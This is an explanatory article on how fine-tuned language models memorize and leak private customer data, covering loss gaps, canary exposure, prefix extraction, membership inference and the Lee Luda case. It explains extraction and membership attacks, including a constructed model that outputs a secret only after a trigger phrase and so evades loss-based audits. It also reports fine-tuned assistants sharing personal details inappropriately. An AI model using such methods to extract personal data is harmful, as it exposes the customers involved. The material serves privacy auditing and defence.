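# Memorization of private customer data in fine-tuned language models

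## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to memorize customer data?

Many companies adapt a general-purpose language model by training it further on their own records, such as support tickets, emails, clinical notes or loan files. The adapted model learns the company's vocabulary and procedures. It can also retain personal details from those records, such as a phone number or a diagnosis, and later output them to someone who has no right to see them. Researchers call this retention memorization. Companies can reduce it, for example, by removing personal details before training or by using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one customer's data can change the trained model.

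### One ticket, before and after training

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in current models are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the software runs the model on real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The score for each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero when the model predicts that token with certainty and grows as the probability shrinks.

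Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. It uses general text and produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, specific dataset, here a company's own records. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, freezes them and trains small matrices whose product the software adds to the frozen weights. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at a common small setting adjusts about 65,500. The company gets a small add-on file for the base model. Because the base weights don't change, anything the model learned about a customer during this fine-tuning is in that file.

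Suppose an internet provider fine-tunes a model on its support tickets, and one of them (an invented one) reads:

> Ticket 20417. Customer: Marta Quill. Router drops the connection every evening after eight. Restart made no difference. Please call back on 617-555-0148.

If each of the last four digits is one token, the base model, which has never seen this ticket, gives each digit about a one in ten chance. The loss is then 2.3 per digit (using natural logarithms), or 9.2 for all four. Training lowers the loss on "0148" by the same procedure as it does on "router". But "router" is predictable from the rest of the sentence and from thousands of similar tickets, while no general rule yields 0148, so the loss on those digits can fall only if the weights change to favour this particular number after this particular text. If the probability of each digit rises to 0.9, the loss on all four falls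 to about 0.4, and a model prompted with the rest of the ticket will produce the right digits about two times in three.

Some of the improvement on a phone number has nothing to do with Marta Quill, though. After a few thousand tickets the model will have learned that "call back on" usually precedes a phone number, that the number has ten digits in groups of three, three and four, and that many of this company's customers have a Boston area code. All of that lowers the loss on her number, and it lowers the loss just as much on the number of someone who never contacted the company. To separate the two effects, one needs a third model, fine-tuned on every ticket except hers. With made-up but plausible figures:

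| | Base model | Fine-tuned without her ticket | Fine-tuned with her ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a phone number follows "call back on" | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that the last four digits are 0148 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 66% |

The top row shows the model learning the format. Memorization is the difference between the last two columns of the bottom row, which is what the model retains about one record beyond what it would have learned from the others. A tester who compared only the base model with the fine-tuned one would see the loss on the whole phone number drop and could mistake format learning for memorization.

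*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, lists this with-and-without comparison as "counterfactual memorization", one of several definitions in use. Most of the others are based on matching text, so a passage counts as memorized if the model reproduces it exactly or nearly so when given the text leading up to it (the prefix). The provider's own helpline number, for example, might appear in ten thousand tickets. The model will reproduce it perfectly, but would still do so if any one of those tickets were left out of training. The number therefore counts as memorized under text matching but not under the counterfactual definition, which seems right when the concern is individual customers.

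The counterfactual definition has two drawbacks. First, retraining a model once per record takes far too much compute, so researchers train a handful of models, each missing a whole block of the data, and compare those. Second, if Marta Quill wrote in thirty times, we learn little from leaving out one ticket because the other twenty-nine also contain her number, so a fair comparison has to leave out all thirty.

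Memorization also comes in degrees. Suppose training had lowered the loss on the four digits only from 9.2 to 6. The model would then give 0148 a probability of about 0.25%, 25 times chance. Someone who asked once would almost certainly get a different number and might conclude that the model retained nothing.

### What a leak consists of

Personally identifiable information, or PII, means details such as a name, email address, phone number or account number. Legal definitions vary. South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020, English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute) begins its definition with information that identifies a living person by full name, resident registration number or image. A support ticket usually contains other details too, such as that a customer's connection fails every evening after eight. This is not PII in the narrow sense, but it may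 be enough for a neighbour to recognise the household.

Extraction means getting a model to output a specific piece of its training data, such as the phone number in ticket 20417. Membership inference means using the model's behaviour to decide only whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they have trained on, so an unusually low loss on the full text of a ticket is a sign that the ticket was in the set. The partly memorized number above is too improbable to come out in a single answer, but it could still contribute to this signal. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats extraction as the more severe threat because it reveals the data itself, while membership inference requires the attacker to already have a candidate record.

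Membership inference can reveal private information even when the attacker already has the text, depending on what the dataset was. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model only on notes from its HIV clinic. Suppose an employer has a short letter from that hospital about an employee, which mentions a follow-up appointment but no diagnosis. If the employer can establish that the letter was in the training data, they learn the diagnosis, even though the model never output it. Membership would be similarly revealing if the data came from a debt-advice service or a divorce lawyer. For a large internet provider, it would show only that someone is a customer, which few people would mind. The attacker also needs the record itself, or text very close to it, and a name alone is generally not enough.

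### Who might query the model, and what they see

How much customer data a model leaks depends heavily on the access people have to it. A customer using a company's support chat sees only finished replies. The company chooses the instructions that precede the conversation, and it can filter replies and cut off anyone who sends too many messages. Most customers will never try to extract private data, but one may still receive another person's phone number by accident.

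A competitor can open an account and see exactly what a customer sees. But the competitor may put in more effort, sending thousands of prompts, and may care more about the customer list than about any one person on it. If the company sells access through an API, the competitor might also get the probabilities of individual tokens, which makes it much easier to estimate the model's loss.

Employees often have access to an internal version of the model with fewer filters. They also know how tickets are formatted. If every record opens with a ticket number, followed by "Customer:" and a name, they can write a prompt that closely matches the training text. Xiong and colleagues report that structured openings of this kind, such as email headers, are especially good at bringing out memorized passages. An employee may also be allowed to use a model trained on a billing database that they can't open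 themselves.

Attackers are most powerful when they hold the model's weights, which the company may have published, shipped inside a product, passed to a contractor or lost in a breach. They can then compute the loss on any text, sample millions of outputs unnoticed and ignore every filter. If the base model is also public, as it often is, they can compare the two models to see what fine-tuning changed. Du and colleagues describe work that does this by choosing, from a large pool of candidate texts, those whose training effect best matches the difference between the two sets of weights. This method identifies likely training data only within a pool the attacker already has, so it is little help in finding a phone number that appears only in the training data.

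### Leaks that do not come from the weights

A support assistant usually has sources of customer data other than its training. The company may put a customer's details into the prompt, or connect the model to a database from which software fetches relevant records and adds them to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). If the assistant gives Marta Quill's number to a stranger, it may have copied the number from the prompt without having memorized it. In that case, the same leak could occur with a base model that had never been fine-tuned.

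If a model leaks customer data from a connected database, the company can fix the leak in an afternoon by deleting the row or restricting who can fetch it. A leak from the model's weights needs a different repair, because the weights contain no row to delete. The first test for telling which kind of leak has occurred is to disconnect the database, clear the prompt and ask the model again.

Fine-tuning can also worsen the second kind of leak, which makes leaks harder to diagnose. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 3,000 examples of real customer-support conversations. They then tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant has access to someone's personal details and must judge whether sharing them is appropriate. Accuracy fell by 17.1% for one model and 18.9% for the other, relative to the score before fine-tuning. Training on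 school mathematics problems had almost no effect on accuracy, and the customer-support training had almost no effect on scores in a general-knowledge test. The personal details in the scenarios appeared only at test time, so memorization cannot explain the result.

A further experiment used two sets of office-assistant conversations with the same requests. In the first set, the assistant asked permission before looking through emails and files, while in the second it used whatever it could access. Training on the second set cut accuracy on the scenarios by 70.2% on average across models, compared with less than 1.5% for the first. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned to use any information available. A company that fine-tunes a model, connects it to customer records and then sees more leaks should therefore not assume that the model memorized the leaked data in its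 weights.

### Lee Luda

The best-known case of a chatbot disclosing the private messages it was built from comes from South Korea, and it is easily mistaken for memorization. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analyzed people's relationships using conversations they submitted from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service. In December 2020 the company launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. The first complaints were about its bigoted remarks. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reports that the chatbot then began to give out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. Scatter Lab suspended it on 12 January 2021.

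On 28 April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in penalties against Scatter Lab for eight violations of the privacy act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, the commission found that the company had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also found that a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not amount to consent.

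Scatter Lab's chatbot, Lee Luda, replied by selecting a message from a database of about 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* gives the same account. So if a reply contained someone's address, the straightforward explanation is that the system copied it from a stored message. The model's weights may also have held personal details, given what it was trained on, but the replies are not evidence either way.

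Scatter Lab also disclosed messages outside the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, it had AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and the sex and relationships of the people involved. The commission held that this information could identify individuals even without surnames.

Scatter Lab disputed part of the story in an interview with Chae (2021), in *[INTERVIEW] Lee Lu-da 2.0*, saying that it had stripped all letters and numbers from the database and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". This does not directly contradict the commission, because its finding about unremoved details concerned the training messages. But stripping letters (presumably Latin ones, since the chatbot spoke Korean) and digits would remove bank account numbers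 and leave Korean names in place.

The company's other defence was weaker, because storing data as numbers doesn't stop a model from reproducing it. Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, reports the company's claim that the model posed no risk of leaking personal information because it stored data as "vector values", or lists of numbers. Every language model stores what it has learned as numbers, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI model from which researchers recovered hundreds of memorized passages by prompting it with partial text.

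In June 2025, after the chatbot had ended, a Seoul court awarded affected users up to 400,000 won each and, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, rejected the argument that Scatter Lab had sufficiently pseudonymized the data. In July, Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the company had appealed.

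By then the company had long since replaced the system with a second version, released in October 2022, that composes its own replies. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that Scatter Lab blocked it from saying sentences written by humans and pseudonymized the personal information in its training data. The new version therefore can't copy out a stored message as the first could. But Lee Luda now generates its replies from the model's weights, so it could leak memorized data. A newly composed sentence can still contain a real person's phone number if the pseudonymization missed it.

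## How is leakage measured, and what does each measure show?

A few conversations with a chatbot like the second Lee Luda can't show whether it retains anyone's messages, so researchers use several measures. Some compare the probabilities a model assigns to text and can detect retention far too weak to cause a leak, while others count how often the model outputs the private text. The two kinds often give different results, so a company's conclusion can depend on which kind it uses.

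### The loss gap

The simplest check starts before fine-tuning. The internet provider sets aside a random sample of its tickets, trains on the rest, and then compares the model's loss on the two groups. The tickets it trained on are members and the ones it held back are non-members. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, define the gap as

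> loss gap = average loss on non-members − average loss on members

The text seen in training and the unseen text have the same format, so learning the format lowers the loss on both and cancels out of the gap between them. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on data with planted email addresses and phone numbers, the gap was 0.358. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token about 1.4 times as much probability when it had seen the text in training.

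The gap is an average over records, so it is weak evidence about any one customer. A model could produce the same gap by retaining every ticket slightly or a few tickets almost perfectly.

### Canary exposure

To study a single secret, testers usually plant an artificial one, which they call a canary. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The provider might add an invented ticket with the line "The reset code is 402918" to its data and fine-tune the model. It then computes the model's loss on that line with each of the million possible six-digit codes in turn. Sorting the codes by loss, lowest first, gives the true code a rank, and

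> exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Its exposure would be about 10 bits if it ranked 1,000th and 1 bit if it ranked 500,000th. Each extra bit halves the share of candidates whose probability under the model is at least as high as the true code's.

Even if a model retained nothing, its average exposure would be above zero, because each canary's rank would be random. Half of all canaries would have an exposure above 1 bit and a quarter above 2. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the expected value as about 1.44 bits. One canary in 32 would exceed 5 bits by chance, which is a good reason to plant many.

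Exposure figures from two studies are comparable only if the number of candidates was the same. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), for instance, uses network identifiers such as IP addresses as canaries and ranks each one against 100 variants in the same format, so the score reflects the particular address and not what addresses look like in general. But the highest possible exposure is then 6.7 bits, the same score a canary in the six-digit test would get for ranking roughly 9,900th out of a million. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) also defines exposure by ranking the canary among a set of reference strings, which is the practical choice when there are too many candidates to score them all.

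A model may never generate a canary, even one that ranks first among the candidates. In one experiment from *The Secret Sharer*, the canary "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion candidates. Yet the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always picking the most likely digit would have produced the wrong number from the first digit. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' emails. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits, ahead of all but one in a thousand candidates, which was far too low for their extraction algorithms to find it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures recovery separately and uses exposure to detect slight effects that don't appear in generated text.

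A canary also has to be hard to guess. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) found that someone without access to the fine-tuned model could reproduce 32.1% of their canaries with less than about 9 bits of unpredictability (9 bits is roughly a one in 500 chance of guessing right), but none of the 39 harder ones. Extracting an easily guessed canary from a model is therefore very weak evidence that the model memorized it.

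### Extraction from a prefix

The most direct test is to prompt the model with the text that precedes a secret and check whether it outputs the secret. Usually the software picks the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), and the secret counts as extractable if the output matches it exactly. For Marta Quill's ticket, the prompt would be everything up to and including "call back on", and the target her phone number. This test assumes a well-informed attacker, since few outsiders would have the rest of the ticket.

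Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so the test needs only one run per prompt, but it can miss a leak. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding got 36 tokens right, then diverged from the passage because the correct token was only the second most likely. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six tries.

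If one sample has probability p of containing the secret, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent samples is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a secret in one sample, it has about a 63% chance of producing it at least once in 100 samples. Testers can calculate the per-sample chance without generating any samples, by running the model once over the secret and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

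In the previous section, the last four digits of the partly memorized phone number had a 0.25% chance of appearing in any one sample. By the same formula, the chance that they appear at least once in 1,000 samples is 92%. The attacker would then need to pick the right number out of a long list. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often check such details by other means, such as dialling the number. Further sampling alone might also identify it, because in 10,000 samples the real ending would appear about 25 times, and each of the others about once if the model spread the remaining probability evenly.

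Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited sampling, the figure levelled off at 9.04%. The greedy test can overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts, because sampling doesn't always pick the most likely token. When an email counted as extractable only if the attacker had at least a 50% chance of getting it, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate. The right number of attempts to use in a test therefore depends on how many the attacker's access allows.

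### Membership inference and reference models

The attacker in a membership test gives each candidate record a score and accuses the record of having been in the training data if the score passes some threshold. The raw loss is a poor score, because a polite two-line ticket has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. A reference model corrects for this. It is a similar model that did not train on the record, and it shows how predictable the text was to begin with. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, give the basic form as a ratio:

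> score = probability of the record under the target model ÷ probability under the reference model

The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is its base model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two only where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token, and measures whether the probabilities there rose or fell during fine-tuning. On GPT-2 with full fine-tuning on news articles, the attack identified 83% of training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of other examples.

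In stronger attacks, the attacker trains their own reference models. For the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), the attacker trains many models on random halves of a pool of data, so each record is in the training set of some models and absent from others. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on a record is more like the losses of the models trained on it or those of the models trained without it. This is close to the with-and-without comparison that defines counterfactual memorization, and it takes just as much computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used 128 reference models per attack and trained more than 4,000 in all.

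Most papers summarise the result as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Because the AUC is an average, it can be close to chance even when a few people are badly exposed. Suppose an attacker can identify 5% of members with certainty but can't tell the other 95% from non-members. The AUC is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

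For this reason, many researchers also report the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker correctly identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags as members). Even this measure can mislead when members are rare. Suppose an attack with a 40% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate is run on 100,000 people, of whom 100 are members. It flags 40 of the members but also 999 of the 99,900 non-members, so only 40 of the 1,039 people flagged, or about 4%, are members.

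| Share of candidates who are members | Accusations that are right, at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 29% |

Experiments usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, only about 8% of the candidates flagged by the GPT-2 attack would be members, even though the attack detects 83% of members. For an employer who already has reason to suspect that an employee attends a particular clinic, the probability of membership is much closer to that in the top row.

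### What a sound test has to rule out

A membership test can score well without detecting any memorization. If the provider trained on tickets from 2024 and used tickets from 2025 as non-members, the test could identify many non-members just because they mention a router launched in 2025. The two groups need to come from the same distribution, which is easiest to ensure by splitting the records at random before training. Testers who use canaries can also check the groups for accidental differences. Noor and colleagues found no significant difference between their member and non-member secrets in length or in the mix of emails and phone numbers.

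A classifier that never sees the model is also a useful check. If it can separate members from non-members using the text alone, a membership attack's result can be attributed to leakage only if the attack scores higher. Maricato (2026), in *LEAK IT*, ran this check on WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark in which members are Wikipedia texts about events before a model's training cutoff and non-members are about later events. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.97, while several published attacks had reported about 0.8 on data collected this way.

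Maricato then used MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members come from the official training and test portions of the Pile, the text collection on which Pythia was trained. A classifier based on dates fell to 0.556, close to chance, but the word counter still scored 0.646. One possible reason is that MIMIR leaves out non-members that overlap heavily with members, which could change the mix of text. The best of four standard loss-based attacks on Pythia 2.8B reached 0.630, no better than the word counter, so its score may reflect differences in the text rather than leakage.

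Extraction tests need a different control, because a model may output some strings in almost any context. For example, it would output the provider's helpline number after "call back on" in any ticket. The tester therefore prompts the model again with unrelated text (a mismatched prefix) and doesn't count the secret as extracted if the model still outputs it.

### Maricato's test of Pythia

Maricato applied both kinds of measure to Pythia, with very different results. For the extraction test, he took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. He prompted the model with the text just before the identifier, drew 32 samples, and looked for an exact match. He then repeated the query with a mismatched prefix. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the identifier after its own prefix but not after the mismatched one.

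On Pythia 6.9B, 83 of the 500 documents leaked, or 16.6% (95% confidence interval 13.6% to 20.1%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. Without the mismatched-prefix control, the email rate would have been 26.7%, so about a fifth of the apparent email leaks were addresses the model also produced in an unrelated context.

The share of documents leaked rose with model size, from 5.6% with 410 million parameters to 8.4% with 1 billion, 12.8% with 2.8 billion and 16.6% with 6.9 billion, while the share that the control discounted stayed at around 6%. Code and configuration files leaked much more often than prose (35.8% against 12.1% on the largest model). A version of Pythia 2.8B trained on deduplicated text leaked no less than the standard one (14.0% against 12.8%, not a significant difference), though the test could have missed a small benefit and the deduplicated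 model had made more passes over its data.

The aggregate membership scores added no detectable information beyond what was in the text itself. Maricato tried several scores based on the model's samples, such as how similar the samples were to one another and how much of the original continuation they recovered. Adding the best combination of similarity scores to the word-counting classifier raised its AUC on MIMIR by 0.016, with a confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.046. Adding the recovery score raised it by 0.009, and that interval also included zero.

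These results show that someone who looked only at the AUC would have had no warning of leaks that 32 samples per document could reveal. However, the results come from different documents, and the MIMIR tests used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so we can't conclude that a membership test would have missed the same 83 documents. Maricato estimates that auditing 1,000 documents with 32 samples each would cost about $20, at $10 per million output tokens.

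I would be more cautious than Maricato about attributing each leak to one document. The mismatched prefix rules out strings that the model outputs everywhere, but not ones that it can infer from the right prefix. If a document mentions Jane Doe of Acme Ltd, a model may produce jane.doe@acme.com without having seen that address. The control also can't distinguish one document from a hundred others with the same header and address, and such duplication is common in code. A stricter test would run the same prompts on documents that the model had not trained on. Pythia is also a pretrained model, so 16.6% is not an estimate for a company's fine-tuned one.

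### Does low membership risk mean low extraction risk?

Membership scores can miss leaks in practice, and Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that this is not just because the attacks are weak, since even a model that truly resists membership inference can be vulnerable to extraction. Membership inference and differential privacy concern how much a record changed the model, which amounts to comparing a text's probability before and after training, but extraction depends only on the probability after training.

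Membership inference and extraction tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model had a 60% chance of generating a standard line from the provider's emails before training on one customer's record, and a 62% chance afterwards. Membership inference would fail because the record made almost no difference, yet anyone could extract the line in one or two tries. Now suppose that training raised the probability of generating a random account number from one in a trillion to one in a million. This millionfold increase would be strong evidence of membership, but an attacker would still need around a million samples to extract the number.

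Extracting a line is arguably harmless if the model could produce it without the customer's record, but Liu and colleagues argue that extraction also matters for other reasons, such as copyright. Che and colleagues prove that, under differential privacy, extraction can exceed a chosen risk level only if the secret was sufficiently easy to guess beforehand. Differential privacy therefore also limits the extraction of a random account number. But much private information is easy to guess. For example, there are a limited number of common diagnoses, and many work email addresses are based on a person's name.

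Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction risk directly, using a definition called (l,b)-inextractability. A model served through an API meets this definition if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ attempts, on average, to extract any passage of at least l tokens from a protected set of texts. The most exposed passage would take about a million attempts to extract if b is 20, while at least one passage comes out on the first try if b is 0.

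To estimate b, the tester runs the model over each protected text and notes the rank of every correct token among the model's predictions. If the correct token ranks third, two others are at least as likely, so its probability can't exceed one third whatever sampling settings the attacker chooses. Multiplying these limits gives a ceiling for the whole passage. Four digits with ranks 1, 1, 2 and 3 have a ceiling of 1 × 1 × ½ × ⅓, or one in six, so b is about 2.6. (When the API reveals only the top few probabilities, the method uses the model's actual probability for tokens ranked lower than that.)

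The result is deliberately pessimistic, because no real attacker knows the best setting for every token in advance and because the most exposed passage sets b for the entire dataset. A low b also doesn't prove memorization, since Liu and colleagues found texts outside the training data that were just as easy to extract. But a pessimistic figure is more useful than an average to a company that wants an upper limit on what its API could leak.

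Their experiments also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether membership scores track extraction. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails, scores based on raw loss correlated fairly well with extraction risk. Scores that corrected for how predictable the text was, including those using a reference model, correlated less. The correction makes a score better at detecting membership but removes information about absolute probability, which extraction depends on. Hayes and colleagues likewise found no correlation between successful membership inference and extraction in their study of LiRA, which uses reference models.

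### Two models built to fool a test

Che and colleagues constructed two extreme cases to show how much the measures can differ. In one, the model has memorized a secret but an attacker can't extract it. For example, the secret might be four tokens from a vocabulary of 16. A model with no information about the secret gives each correct token a probability of one in 16. The constructed model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, but gives the same probability to three random decoys at every step. The loss on the secret falls sharply, so a loss-based test detects it. But an attacker finds 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely sequences and can't tell which is real.

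The researchers reproduced this with Pythia 410M. A loss test perfectly separated the secrets from unseen text, but a list of 16 guesses contained the right answer in only one of 16 trials, as chance would predict. Whether the secret is safe depends on its length and on whether the attacker can check guesses, because the model still narrows 65,536 possibilities to 256, and someone could dial 256 phone numbers. Ordinary training may never produce decoys spread this evenly, a question Che and colleagues leave open.

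The other model behaves exactly like the base model on the customer's record, so every test that uses the loss on that record finds nothing. But after a trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the record, it outputs the secret word for word. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B to respond to such a trigger. The models output the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger, but never after the text that normally preceded the secret.

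Ordinary fine-tuning did not hide the secret completely. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best standard membership test detected between 8% and 23% at a 5% false-positive rate. For secrets of 16 tokens it detected at least 94%, and LiRA detected secrets of every length. The researchers produced a model that no membership test could flag only by leaving the base model unchanged and adding separate software that returned the secret when the input contained the trigger. A company fine-tuning on its own tickets is unlikely to build such a system by accident. The possibility matters more if a contractor did the training and the company is relying on a loss-based test that found no leakage to show that the model is safe.

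### Do the scores pick out the right customers?

Noor and colleagues tested whether a privacy score can identify which records are most likely to leak after ordinary fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They planted 800 real-looking email addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times, and tried to extract every one by greedy decoding. Across the four models, two training methods and three random seeds, 3,613 of 19,200 attempts succeeded.

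They then looked only at these planted secrets, all of which were members, and checked whether the extracted ones had higher scores than the rest. Loss had an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 0.691, meaning that it ranks a random extracted secret above a random unextracted one about 69% of the time. Exposure scored 0.689, and Window-Based Comparison, a recent membership attack, scored only 0.544.

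Loss and exposure should nearly tie, because exposure here is a rank based on the loss. Noor and colleagues contrast the membership attack's low figure of 0.544 with the AUCs above 0.96 that the same attack achieved at detecting members, but those AUCs came from a separate set of training runs. In the runs that produced the 0.544, the attack's AUC for detecting members was between about 0.51 and 0.74. It was therefore a fairly weak membership test in this setting, and the experiment can't show how well a strong one would predict extraction.

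The figures for loss also varied widely, from 0.508 for one model, which is no better than chance, to 0.748 for another. A company that ranked its records by loss and ran extraction tests only on those that looked most likely to leak would probably find more leaks than by choosing records at random, but would miss many.

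## Does fine-tuning leak more than pretraining?

The email addresses and phone numbers in Maricato's test leaked from a pretrained model, but companies mostly worry about the records they add by fine-tuning. Many researchers expect those records to be at greater risk. Membership inference results support this, because attacks that barely beat chance on pretrained models often work well on fine-tuned ones. There is less evidence on extraction, and the results conflict.

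### Why fine-tuning might leak more

A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than a pretraining dataset. If the internet provider fine-tunes on 10,000 tickets, each ticket is one part in 10,000 of the data. In a pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, a 100-token ticket would be one part in 2.1 billion. With so few fine-tuning records, a model can lower its loss by fitting individual tickets as well as the patterns they share.

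Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found a related effect within pretraining. They attacked copies of Pythia saved at different points in training, each time using text from the latest 100 training steps as members. For most model sizes, the attacks worked best early on, when the model had seen little data for its size, and gradually became less effective.

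Companies also tend to make several passes over their data when fine-tuning, while pretraining usually makes about one. In their study of LiRA, Hayes and colleagues trained one small model on a set of texts once and another on half of those texts twice, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, although having fewer texts may explain some of the increase. Even one pass over a small dataset can let an attack identify many of the texts in it. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on news articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, their attack identified 54.1% of the training articles after the first pass and 90.2% after the third.

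Models also train on fine-tuning records last, and they partly forget what they learned earlier. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found that the probability of a batch of text jumped just after the model trained on it, and that much of this gain later disappeared. In the LiRA study, texts from late in pretraining also tended to be easier to detect as training data, though text length complicated the pattern.

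Finally, company records may contain text that the base model predicts poorly. Training on a token pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. A digit of Marta Quill's phone number with a probability of 0.1 therefore gets a push nine times as strong as a word with a probability of 0.9.

None of these conditions is unique to fine-tuning. A pretraining run can repeat a record fifty times or place it in the last batch, and a large company could fine-tune a model with a single pass over ten million tickets. So finding that fine-tuned models leak more would not by itself show that the stage of training causes the difference.

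### Membership inference on pretrained models

Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using MIMIR, the benchmark that Maricato later reused. On the largest model trained on deduplicated text, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.558 over the whole Pile. No attack passed 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub.

They attributed this to the huge dataset, the single training pass and the blurred line between members and non-members. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out medical paper, for example, also appeared in the training data, so a model can have trained on much of the text in a "non-member".

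But all five attacks were fairly weak, so the result could have meant either that pretrained models retain little about each text or that the attacks missed what the models retain. The LiRA study by Hayes and colleagues did much to settle this. They trained models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters for one pass over web text, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

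LiRA's AUC showed no steady trend by model size. It ranged from 0.547, for a model with 489 million parameters, to 0.699, for one with 85 million, and was 0.553 for the largest model. Pretraining therefore leaves a detectable trace, but the test is mediocre even for an attacker who trains 128 similar models. The AUC exceeded 0.7 only when the researchers departed from normal practice, for example by making more passes over the data.

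Averages over web text may not apply to unusual strings, so Bordt and Pawelczyk's canaries are useful here. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. To save money, they ran ten experiments in one training run. Together, the experiments altered 1.8% of the data.

One experiment compared canaries made with rare tokens, random tokens and model-generated text. The rare-token canaries leaked most and the random ones least. Showing the model a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured risk. A rare-token canary was detectable even after a single appearance, whereas a standard loss attack on ordinary text seen once found no signal. So an unusual string may be detectable even if it appears only once among billions of others. A phone number is probably closer to the random-token canaries, though, since its digits are common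 and only their order is unusual.

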